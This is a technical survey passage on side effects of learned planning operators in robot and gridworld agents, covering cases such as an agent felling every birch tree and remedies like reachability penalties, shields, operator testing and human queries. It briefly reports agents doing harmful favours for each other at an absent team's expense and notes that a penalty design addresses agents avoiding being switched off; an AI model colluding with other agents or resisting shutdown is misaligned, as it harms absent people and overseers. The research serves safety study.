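The clearest published example of an unlisted change that caused trouble for the planner comes from *RAPid-Learn*. In the hardest of its tasks, ordinary trees no longer yield rubber. The agent has to find a rubber tree, place a tap in front of it and extract the rubber there. The original operator, slightly shortened, looks like this:

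```
extractrubber
  preconditions:  facing(tree_log)
                  holding(tree_tap)
  effects:        one more rubber in the inventory
```

After some training, the agent gets its rubber, but the next step of the original plan, breaking a tree, fails because rubber trees are unbreakable. The paper describes this as a learned executor breaking another operator in the plan.

The published operators suggest why it happens. `extractrubber` lists no change to what the agent is facing, so in the planner's model the agent is still in front of an ordinary tree and can break it immediately. This was true in the old world, but the learned behaviour takes the agent to a rubber tree and leaves it there. The behaviour also places the tap in the world, although the operator implies that the agent keeps it. This does no harm because the agent doesn't need the tap again.

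*RAPid-Learn* rewards the agent only if the planner can find a plan from the state where the repair ends. Such a plan could exist here, since the agent could walk to an ordinary tree and break that one. But in the published algorithm the agent goes back to its original plan, which doesn't include that walk, instead of following the plan found for the reward check.

The agent solved the problem by training a second executor for the step that now failed, so the side effect required additional training but did no lasting damage. The side effect wasn't entirely due to the learned policy. Rubber now comes only from rubber trees, so any successful repair requires going to one, and the agent would have had to walk back afterwards to match the old operator's description.

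In a more drastic case, Goel and colleagues' crafting agent broke every birch tree when birches stopped giving rubber. Their method copies the new operator's effects from the failed one, so they would not include the loss of the birches. The agent could have reached its goal without this loss by walking to an oak. The original model already had an operator for breaking trees, so it allowed the agent to fell birches, but it excluded the possibility that trying to collect rubber could destroy them all.

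### When a new skill makes an old predicate wrong

ReSYNC describes a side effect in its drawer task. The robot learns to push a block away from a hammer, and the push may also move a nearby drawer. The IsOpen predicate the robot learned earlier can then be wrong, because its classifier was never trained on a drawer in such a position.

To deal with this, ReSYNC retrains its old classifiers whenever it adds a skill. It first works out how the new skill affects each existing predicate, and then adjusts the classifiers to fit the new data. To test whether this matters, *Recover, Discover, Plan* compares success rates with and without retraining after the second stage of Blocked Stacking:

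| Tasks | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Second-stage training tasks | 67 percent | 28 percent |
| Second-stage unseen tasks | 84 percent | 47 percent |
| First-stage tasks | 76 percent | 76 percent |

These large drops show that adding a skill to a model can make it unreliable, even if the old operators don't change. This is a serious problem for any system that keeps adding operators.

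These results are weaker evidence about side effects. Blocked Stacking has no drawer, so the experiment doesn't test the disturbed-drawer example. The second stage also introduces a new kind of obstacle, a large movable one. An old classifier might fail because the new skill has moved something, or because it was never trained on a block next to such an obstacle. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since both fit the results. Performance without retraining was worst on the training tasks, where the new obstacle always appears with the old one, and it didn't fall at all on first-stage tasks, where the new obstacle is absent.

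The experiment also measures task success, not damage. A robot that shoved three other blocks across the table and then stacked the right two would count as successful. Retraining only gives the planner a better description of the result. It doesn't change the policy, so the robot will push just as hard as before.

In some cases retraining might hide the disturbance. If ReSYNC models a skill as leaving a predicate unchanged, training penalizes the classifier for giving different answers before and after the skill runs. Suppose the robot's push usually leaves the drawer alone but sometimes closes it by a few centimetres. Training would then favour classifying the drawer as open in both positions. Examples of pulling counteract this, because they train the classifier to treat a drawer that the robot has to pull as not open. The predicate would therefore probably register only large movements,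 which is convenient for the planner but leaves the small ones out of the model. If a push closes the drawer consistently, however, ReSYNC can list this as an effect of the skill, and the planner will take it into account.

### Nobody seems to have measured this directly

No published study appears to measure how often learned planning operators cause side effects. The papers on SPOTTER, *RAPid-Learn* and ReSYNC report rewards, success rates and training times. Lu and colleagues check for unintended changes to other objects when judging whether their robot arm succeeded, but a single success rate doesn't separate these failures from others.

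The nearest measurements come from robot policies that don't use a symbolic planner. *RoboPRO* (2026) tests learned policies in clean and cluttered scenes. Even in clean scenes, robots touched furniture or objects they weren't supposed to move, with collision rates between 0.09 and 0.15. In cluttered scenes, the main problem was contact with other objects along the way. One robot knocked down a bottle while carrying something past it, and another hit a shelf while moving a drink to a table. The most successful policy in clutter also had the lowest overall collision rate, so a policy can do the task well while disturbing less around it.

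Learned operators don't always cause such side effects. *Back to the Future* (2026) tests ways of taking an object out of a cabinet that contains 5, 10 or 20 others. Moving the object straight towards the exit can succeed, but it disturbs many of the other objects. Keeping 5 millimetres away from everything avoids this, but the robot gets the object out less often as the cabinet gets fuller. A success rate alone would make the first method look better than it is, because it doesn't count the disturbed objects.

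Given these results, learned operators that move a robot arm are likely to cause side effects, since they use similar policies trained with rewards that are no stricter. But the results don't show how often this would happen. The rate could differ because a planner uses a learned operator for only one step, which gives the robot less time to knock things over than a whole task would, and because the planner may use it in rooms that look nothing like the training scenes.

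Deciding what counts as a side effect is part of the difficulty. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, argues that counting every contact is too strict, because a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup or push something aside to reach its target. The paper proposes counting harmful consequences instead. However, its measure covers only objects that the robot needs for the task, so it would leave out the vase by the door.

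*Inhabitant* (2026), a system that controls simulated people in furnished rooms, uses a simpler rule that counts an object as disturbed if it ends up more than 5 centimetres from where it started and moving it wasn't part of the task. This rule needs no fluents and would apply to the vase whether or not the planner tracks it. It would miss a vase that cracked without moving, and would count a chair even if someone would have been glad to have it out of the way.

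### Damage during training and damage afterwards

A learned operator can be harmless even if the agent caused damage while learning it. At the start of training, SPOTTER's agent picks a random action 90 percent of the time, and this share falls towards 5 percent. These random actions can break things by accident. The finished executor takes no random actions, so the only damage left comes from the policy's preferred route, such as the five-action path through the vase. More training removes the accidents but makes the policy follow that route more consistently.

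Training can easily do more total damage than the finished operator. SPOTTER had 20,000 training episodes for the blocked door. If the agent broke a vase in only 1 percent of them, it would break 200 vases. A finished operator that breaks a vase in 30 percent of runs would have to run about 670 times to break as many.

Breaking the 200 vases does no real harm in a simulator, which is a good reason to train there. ReSYNC, for example, trains in a simulator that it can reset, while each test allows only one attempt. But resetting also means that damage doesn't affect later training, because each new attempt begins with an intact vase, however many the agent has broken before.

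The crafting agent in *RAPid-Learn* can waste its wood on sticks while exploring, and it learns not to because it is penalized for dead ends. It therefore learns to avoid only the damage that spoils its own task. An agent that learned outside a simulator would be left with the effects of every mistake it made while learning.

Conversely, a policy that did no harm in the simulator can cause trouble in the real world. In the Lego task, ReSYNC's real gripper got stuck in a gap during a learned movement, and the robot couldn't recover. In another run, misaligned camera images led the gripper to collide with the box. The researchers attribute such failures of the learned skill to differences between simulation and reality, but they give only examples and don't say how often the failures occurred. Training in simulation also can't reveal damage to things the simulator leaves out, and a simulated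 kitchen probably won't include every object in the real one.

### Handwritten operators leave things out too

Operators written by people also omit effects, so it would be unfair to compare learned operators with a perfect model. In SPOTTER's gridworld, the handwritten operator for picking something up doesn't list the fact that lifting the ball clears the door. `extractrubber` was correct only as long as every tree was ordinary. Gil's experiments in the 1990s studied how to repair omissions like these, and the frame problem is older. If "excluded by the original model" means "absent from its list of effects", programs written by people often make excluded changes too.

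A short list of effects is still a safer guide to a handwritten program than to a learned policy. The closed-world convention works because most actions leave most things unchanged, and programmers help to keep it that way. A programmer who writes a routine for walking to an object will not normally send the robot through a vase, even if the specification doesn't mention vases. Reinforcement learning selects only for reaching the subgoal quickly, so a learned policy may take a route through the vase.

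On the other hand, an agent that has practised a behaviour thousands of times has a record of what else changes, whereas a person writing an operator relies on memory and imagination. Lorang and colleagues take their operators' effects directly from observed changes in the fluents. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* proves that its learned operators are *sound* over the recorded data, meaning that for every recorded transition, at least one operator applies in the state before it and predicts exactly the state after it. The learned model therefore accounts for every recorded change in a tracked predicate.

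This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when an outcome varies. Suppose the record contains runs in which the vase broke and runs in which it didn't, and no fluent distinguishes them beforehand. The method makes a separate operator for each set of effects:

```
move-ball-1                      move-ball-2
  effects: not blocked(door)       effects: not blocked(door)

not intact(vase)
```

Each run matches one of the two operators, so the model is sound over the data. But both operators apply in the same states and run the same policy. A planner that has to keep the vase intact will choose `move-ball-1`, as though choosing it could keep the vase from breaking, but the vase will still break in 30 percent of runs.

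Bi-Model, the system of Lorang and colleagues, could lose the connection between clearing the door and breaking the vase. It compares the fluents before and after each small action. If the vase breaks two actions before the ball is out of the way, Bi-Model treats the two events as separate transitions and adds a separate operator for each to its imaginary model. The published algorithm also stores each distinct transition only once, so it doesn't record whether the vase broke in one run or in a thousand.

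A record contains only what happened in the recorded runs. If each run has a 30 percent chance of breaking the vase, ten runs will include at least one breakage 97 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, a hundred runs will include no breakage more than a third of the time. Runs from early in training are also a poor guide, because they include accidents caused by random exploration and may not include the shortcut that the finished policy takes.

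People could check a handwritten operator the same way, by running its program many times and comparing the results with its description. The main advantage of learned operators is that this data already exists.

### Why a useful operator may leave changes out

Even with complete records, an agent often can't learn good operators by listing every change it has seen. *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict* (Kumar, McClinton and colleagues, 2022) shows why. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot collects books from around a living room, and the predicate Reachable(x) is true if the robot is close enough to pick up x. When the robot moves to one book, it may also end up within reach of another book, two board games and a video game. An operator that predicts all of this fits only that arrangement of objects, so each new room needs a different operator.

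Their method therefore asks which fluents are *necessary*. At the end of a plan, these are the fluents in the goal. Going backwards, the fluents that are necessary before a step are

pre(o) ∪ (those necessary afterwards ∖ the fluents that o makes true)

This is almost the same calculation as SPOTTER's regression. The operator has to predict a change only if it makes a necessary fluent true. Kumar and colleagues learned operators from up to 50 demonstrations, with handwritten programs for the robot's movements, and compared them with operators that predict every observed change. The table shows how often the planner solved new tasks within a time limit, in percent:

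| Task | Only necessary changes | Every observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Painting objects | 99 | 99 |
| Painting objects in clutter | 99 | 0 |
| Opening presents | 100 | 83 |
| Collecting cans | 77 | 0 |
| Sorting books | 69 | 0 |

Predicting every effect of an action does no harm when the action changes little. In a cluttered room, though, an action has many side effects, and tracking them all would make it nearly impossible to plan how to reach the books. Most of these side effects are trivial, such as a board game coming within reach.

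Kumar and colleagues don't simply ignore the other changes, however. Their operators may leave out facts that have become true, but they must not claim that something is still true when the data shows otherwise. When the robot moves to a book, the operator withdraws every other claim about what is within reach:

```
move-to(?book)
  effects:  Reachable(?book)
            for every other object x, Reachable(x) is no longer guaranteed
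```

If the robot had broken a vase in even one of the demonstrations that such an operator covers, the planner would stop assuming that the vase was intact after that action. Because the operator doesn't name the vase, the planner would drop this assumption for the whole predicate and no longer count on any other object being intact either. This lies between the two readings in the vase example, because the planner gives up the predictions that experience has contradicted and keeps the rest, whereas a planner using SPOTTER's operators gives up everything they don't list.

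After the first breakage, such a planner would no longer be wrong about the vase, but it would still treat the vase as no more important than a board game. Under the rule for necessary fluents, an intact vase matters only if it appears in the goal or a later step.

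## How can unwanted effects be kept out of learned operators?

The vase next to the blocked door breaks because the agent's reward doesn't depend on it. A system could correct this while the policy trains, before the new operator joins the model, or when the planner chooses a plan, and at any of these points it could ask a person. No published study seems to have tried any of these remedies on an operator learned after a plan failed, so the evidence comes from other settings:

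| When it acts | Remedy | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Require chosen fluents to keep their values | Not tested on learned operators |
| During training | Penalize lost or changed options | Reinforcement learning, mostly in small gridworlds |
| During training | Block forbidden actions | Gridworld planning with a complete model |
| Before the operator joins the model | Run it many times and record what changes | Not tested as an entry requirement |
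| During planning | Prefer plans with fewer side effects | Planning problems with handwritten operators |
| With people | Ask permission or learn from feedback | Simulated navigation, box pushing and driving |

One reason for the gap is that research on side effects has had little contact with symbolic planning. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that, with few exceptions, researchers have studied side effects in Markov decision processes, often with reinforcement learning, rather than in symbolic planning.

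### Requiring chosen fluents to stay the same

SPOTTER gives every new operator an empty list of static fluents. If intact(vase) were on that list, the planner could count on the vase surviving, and the executor would have to make sure that it did. Let s₀ be the simulator state in which the executor started, g its subgoal and X the static fluents. The executor could then stop in state s only if

d(s) ⊇ g ∪ restrict(d(s₀), X)

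The learner would get its reward of 1 only in these states, whereas now it gets the reward wherever d(s) ⊇ g. An agent that broke the vase would get no reward for the rest of the attempt. The executor would also need a time limit, because it could never meet its stopping rule after the agent broke the vase.

Accurate handwritten executors already follow this rule, but Sarathy and colleagues leave the learning of operators with static fluents to future work. Because the executor has to store its starting state, SPOTTER's table of values would need a separate copy for each combination of the static fluents' starting values. Ten static fluents have up to 1,024 combinations, so a room with 13,440 arrangements would need almost 14 million entries for each action.

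However, the agent wouldn't need 1,024 times as much practice, because the starting values affect which results earn a reward but not what an action does. A Q-learner can therefore update every copy of the table after each action, much as HyGOAL replays one attempt with several goals.

A simpler version is to list intact(vase) as both a precondition and an effect. An ordinary option can then carry out the operator, because the required value is always the same. But the planner can't use the operator once the vase is broken, even though there is nothing left to protect. A static fluent would allow either value as long as it didn't change.

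The main objection to declaring fluents static is that somebody has to choose them. A designer may protect the vase but forget the lamp, and declaring every fluent static can make the task impossible. In SPOTTER's published operator, the agent starts out facing object 15 and has to finish facing the ball. If nexttofacing(agent, obj0015) were static, no end state would satisfy both conditions. A reasonable compromise would be to protect facts about the condition of objects, such as whether they are intact or clean, and let the agent's position change. This wouldn't prevent every unwanted effect, but it would protect a lamp the designer forgot, provided the model had a fluent for the lamp's condition.

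### Penalizing lost options

A penalty can discourage damage that nobody has listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the reward r with

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it (here d is not the detector), and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

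d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a deterministic world it equals γᵣᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps needed, and it is 0 if the agent can't reach y. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty applies only to irreversible changes. Moving a ball brings no penalty because the agent can put it back, but breaking a vase does, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

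The choice of baseline matters more than one might expect. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. It earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, and then put the vase back to escape the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. (SPOTTER's executors would have less opportunity to undo their work anyway, since they stop as soon as the subgoal holds.)

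One test of relative reachability is very close to the blocked-door puzzle. A box is in the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. On a scale where 0 means the corner route and 1 the safe route, an agent with no penalty scored 0 and agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Agents with a cruder penalty, based only on whether they could return to the baseline state, also scored 0, because either push makes an exact return impossible and so incurs the same penalty.

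For each test, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included safety. The scores therefore show how well the penalty can work when β is well tuned, but a designer who hasn't thought of the vase has no such measure to tune it with.

In SPOTTER, the penalty would go into the subgoal learner's reward. In the vase example, the five-action route through the vase is worth only 0.03 more than the eight-action route around it. If the vase is intact in half of all states and the agent could reach all of them, breaking it gives a deviation of 0.5, so a β of about 0.06 would be enough to make the agent walk around it. But penalties also lower the values that SPOTTER compares with its threshold of 0.9, so it could reject a reliable operator for a small side effect. The learner should therefore choose actions using the penalized values and keep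 a separate estimate, without the penalty, to judge reliability.

The exact calculation isn't feasible for large environments because it compares all pairs of states, and 13,440 states make about 180 million pairs. It also needs a simulator to predict what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions another approach, in which an agent uses the order in which observations normally occur to learn which actions are irreversible.

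### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ in addition to its task. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could still collect after taking action a. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing (∅):

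penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), with scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with any goal that involves the vase, so even goals nobody cares about can help detect the damage. Five random reward functions were enough in the gridworld where a crate can end up in a corner. The agents trained for 6,000 episodes and learned the auxiliary values from the same experience as the task, so extra reward functions require more computation but not separate practice for each one.

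In these tests, an episode ended at the goal, after which the agent could collect no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. When a learned operator's executor reaches its subgoal, the agent can still act, so the executor's auxiliary learners should continue to count what the agent could do afterwards. Otherwise every new operator would receive the maximum penalty just for stopping.

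Turner and colleagues' method also penalizes gains, because an agent penalized only for losses could avoid being switched off without being penalized for it. But an agent that clears a door gains access to another room. In theory this gain is small, because an agent that knows how to move the ball could already have reached the room in a few more steps. An agent that is still learning doesn't know this, so its estimates may jump when the door is first clear, and the penalty would then discourage the discovery SPOTTER depends on. Relative reachability doesn't have this problem because it ignores gains. To avoid discouraging discovery, it would be safer to apply either penalty only to the subgoal learners and leave the exploration learner's reward alone.

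Researchers have since used attainable utility preservation outside tiny grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that both penalties needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single random reward function to train an agent that completed its task and avoided many side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjusted the weight of a similar penalty automatically, raising it after each violation and lowering it otherwise. They tested this on coding tasks and text-based games.

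Even a well-chosen penalty can discourage useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the harm, but partly because the agents cooperated less. Reporting the errors that earlier actions had caused worked better. The rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9 to 25.5 percent when the report listed the edited files, and to 20.7 percent when it identified the code responsible. The agents also granted more favours overall. These agents have little in common with a robot arm, but the result suggests that a learner should be told specifically what it broke.

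### Blocking forbidden actions

An agent usually has to cause some unwanted effects, such as broken vases, before it can learn from a penalty to avoid them. A *shield* is a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent can choose them, so it also works during exploration. With a shield, a Q-learner's update must use the highest estimate among only the permitted actions in the next state. Otherwise, its estimates would include the value of forbidden shortcuts.

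Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use a strict version of this idea in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. They divide the features of the world into free ones, locked ones and ones whose status the agent doesn't know. Their agent finds the best plan that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed, if such a plan exists.

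A shield requires a model that predicts what each action will do. In a gridworld, the shield only has to block "forward" when a vase is in the next cell. A robot arm can hit a vase with its elbow while its gripper is somewhere else, so its shield would need a good physical model of the whole arm and everything near it.

Krakovna and colleagues object that fixed constraints are too rigid. A rule against irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. A penalty lets the robot break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough. This flexibility is dangerous for the museum robot, since a large enough reward for fetching the cloth would also justify smashing the display case. A shield would prevent that, and the robot would fail at the task, as it should. Where a mistake could do serious harm, it seems better to start with a shield and let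 a person lift individual restrictions.

### Testing an operator before the planner uses it

An agent could finish training and then run its new behaviour from many different starting states, comparing all the fluents before and after. The agent should use the final policy without random exploration, because that is the behaviour the planner will rely on. The results would determine how the operator describes each fluent:

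- If a fluent changes in every run, it becomes an effect.
- If it never changes, it becomes static, and the planner can rely on it.
- If it changes only in some situations, the agent can look for a precondition that rules those situations out.
- If no precondition separates the cases, the fluent's value after the operator is unknown.

Most of the 139 facts that SPOTTER's published operator leaves unknown probably never change. Declaring these facts static would help SPOTTER a lot even if there were no unwanted effects to prevent, because the planner could use the operator in more plans.

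The number of runs depends on how rare a side effect the test has to catch. If an unlisted change occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the agent needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
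|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

If one unlisted change occurs, the agent needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support the 1 percent limit, and it must have planned the longer test from the start. An agent that kept adding runs until the results looked good would pass too easily. The agent also needs a fresh set of runs to test its list of effects, since the list will always fit the runs used to write it.

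Three hundred runs would add little to the 20,000 episodes SPOTTER used for training in its gridworld. Because that world is deterministic, the agent could instead try every starting state the operator covers and find all the failures, including those that don't show up in SPOTTER's average value. For a robot arm with episodes of 1,000 steps, 300 runs would take about four hours at 20 actions per second, plus two and a half hours if a person needed 30 seconds to reset the scene each time. ReSYNC already collects 1,000 runs in simulation to describe its first block-stacking skill. If a separate set of that size contained no unlisted changes, the rate of such changes would be below 0.3 percent.

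The main objection to testing is that it only covers situations like the ones tested. If no test run had a vase near the door, 300 clean runs give no evidence about vases near doors. Varying the starting states helps, and a system like ReSYNC can place objects deliberately, including fragile ones close to the robot's path. Even a low rate of damage adds up over many uses, so the agent should keep comparing fluents after the operator is added to the model, and stop treating a fluent as static as soon as it changes.

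### Choosing a plan that changes less

Once an operator lists its side effects, the planner can try to avoid them. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, do this with ordinary planning software by adding bookkeeping steps to the end of every plan. For each fluent that the goal doesn't mention, the planner must take a step with no penalty if the fluent has its original value, or a step with a penalty of 1 if it doesn't. The plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one that leaves the fewest of these fluents changed.

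A second version counts harm to others. The planner takes a snapshot of the world at the end of its plan and checks which goals other agents could still reach from there. In one test, a truck drives to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches, after which animals can't enter those cells. The truck can clean up to three cells on the way. The table shows how many of the other agents' goals became unreachable, along with the planning time:

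| Problem | Ordinary plan | Fewest changed fluents | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and wildlife | 3 goals, 0.5 seconds | 3 goals, 20.2 seconds | 1 goal, 38.0 seconds |
| Floor tiles, third problem | 1 goal, 0.5 seconds | 0 goals, 18.5 seconds | 0 goals, 97.2 seconds |
| Storage, third problem | 2 goals, 0.4 seconds | 0 goals, 7.0 seconds | 0 goals, 16.2 seconds |

The truck changed 13 fluents instead of 17, but this didn't help the animals at all. Counting changes treats every oily cell alike, even though what matters to a beaver is whether the oil lies between it and a tree. Counting blocked goals works better here, but someone has to list the goals, and planning took far longer.

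Klassen and colleagues also point out a weakness of penalties based only on the agent's own abilities. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf loses no options because it can still reach the tool, but shorter people can't. Their planner can take those people's goals into account too.

Counting side effects depends on accurate operators. If a closed-world operator omits the broken vase, the planner counts no side effect. With SPOTTER's operators, the planner could overcount instead, because the method would need a rule for unknown values. If it treated each one as a change, moving the ball would appear to have 139 side effects. Testing the operator first would make the count meaningful.

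An agent learns a new operator because it had no other plan, so the planner may have no alternative to using that operator. It can still add steps to avoid an unwanted effect. If testing shows that the vase breaks only when it stands next to the door, the planner can have the robot move the vase first. This makes the plan take longer, as cleaning does in the truck example, but it needs no further training.

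Some conditions should never hold, even briefly. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) developed planning methods for a condition that must stay false throughout a plan, including ways to learn which states inevitably lead to it. But with learned operators, the planner predicts only the states between operators. An operator's policy could take the agent through a forbidden area and out again before the operator ends, so the executor would need a shield as well.

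### Asking which changes are acceptable

An agent cannot calculate which side effects its owner would mind, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask, while trying to keep the number of questions small. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door.

The agent first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature. The resulting route dirties the carpet, so the agent adds the carpet to the features it might ask the owner about. It then treats the carpet as off-limits and plans again, which adds a box and a door to the list. It continues until no new features appear. The agent doesn't ask about another box and an outside door, because no sensible route would change them whatever the owner said. If it may ask about only a few features, it chooses the set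 that minimizes its worst-case regret.

That method assumes the agent already has a safe policy and wants a better one, but an agent at an impasse may not have a safe policy. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions that will either yield a safe policy or prove that none exists. This would suit the museum robot, which could learn that it isn't allowed to break the glass and then report that it can't get the cloth.

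These agents have a complete model of the world, so they can work out what a route would change without taking it, and if the owner refuses, replanning takes only computing time. The method is harder to use with SPOTTER, whose agent finds out what its policy changes by training and running it. If the owner refuses a change, the agent has to train again with that feature locked, which could take thousands more episodes, and it can never prove that no safe policy exists. The agent would do better to ask about obviously fragile objects before training and save the remaining questions for changes it discovers during testing.

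### Learning from corrections

People often don't recognize an unwanted effect until they see it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that learns about such effects after deployment, for example that pushing a box across a rug makes the rug dirty. The robot gathers feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again. The model uses features such as the type of surface, so feedback about one patch of rug also applies to the rest.

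The robot gives its task priority, but it may sacrifice a limited amount of task performance, called the *slack*, to avoid side effects. It works out how much slack it needs by comparing its best plan with the best plan that uses no harmful actions. If each action has a penalty of 1, the robot in the vase example needs a slack of three to walk around the vase. The slack is easier to set than β or λ because the owner can decide how many extra steps a vase is worth. However, the robot will break the vase if going around it takes more extra steps than the slack allows.

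Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulated box pushing and driving. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and shows it a better action, needed the fewest examples. Asking a person to approve randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced damage after 500 questions, provided the person rejected actions that caused mild damage as well as severe damage. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contain no information about places the person didn't go. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the robot chooses the form of feedback it expects to learn the most from.

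When someone corrects a learned operator, the robot could retrain it with the new penalty while the planner stops using the old version. However, the method is meant for minor damage, since some damage has to happen before anyone complains. People also have to watch the robot, which becomes harder as it learns more skills. *Skill1* (2026) describes a language-model agent that builds its own library of skills. It warns that such a library could accumulate harmful sequences of actions, and recommends human oversight and limits on what the agent can do.

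### Damage that no fluent describes

Static fluents, operator tests and careful planning can't protect the vase if the model has no fluent for it, a limit Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a robot that learns from feedback can't learn to protect rugs if its sensors don't distinguish them from bare floor.

The reachability and attainable-utility penalties can do better because they work on the simulator's raw states. If the simulator represents whether a vase is broken, breaking it makes some states unreachable, even if the planner has no symbol for a broken vase. The trained policy would then avoid breaking the vase, but the planner still couldn't predict the damage or accept a goal that mentions it.

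A system could give the planner that ability by learning a new predicate from people's complaints. ReSYNC trains predicates from guesses about how each skill changes them. Complaints would make those guesses unnecessary here, because each complaint would mark a run in which the predicate was true before and false afterwards, and runs without complaints would suggest that it stayed the same. The learned predicate could then be added to the list of static fluents or to the goal. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would probably need many complaints, or a simulator, where breaking vases does no harm.

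A person can also change the robot's surroundings, which requires no new predicate or retraining. Saisubramanian and colleagues show a person sample runs of the robot's plan and let them make small changes, such as covering the rug. This can prevent damage that the robot could not otherwise avoid, as long as the person can predict where the robot will go. In the vase example, the person would move the vase away from the door before the robot starts.
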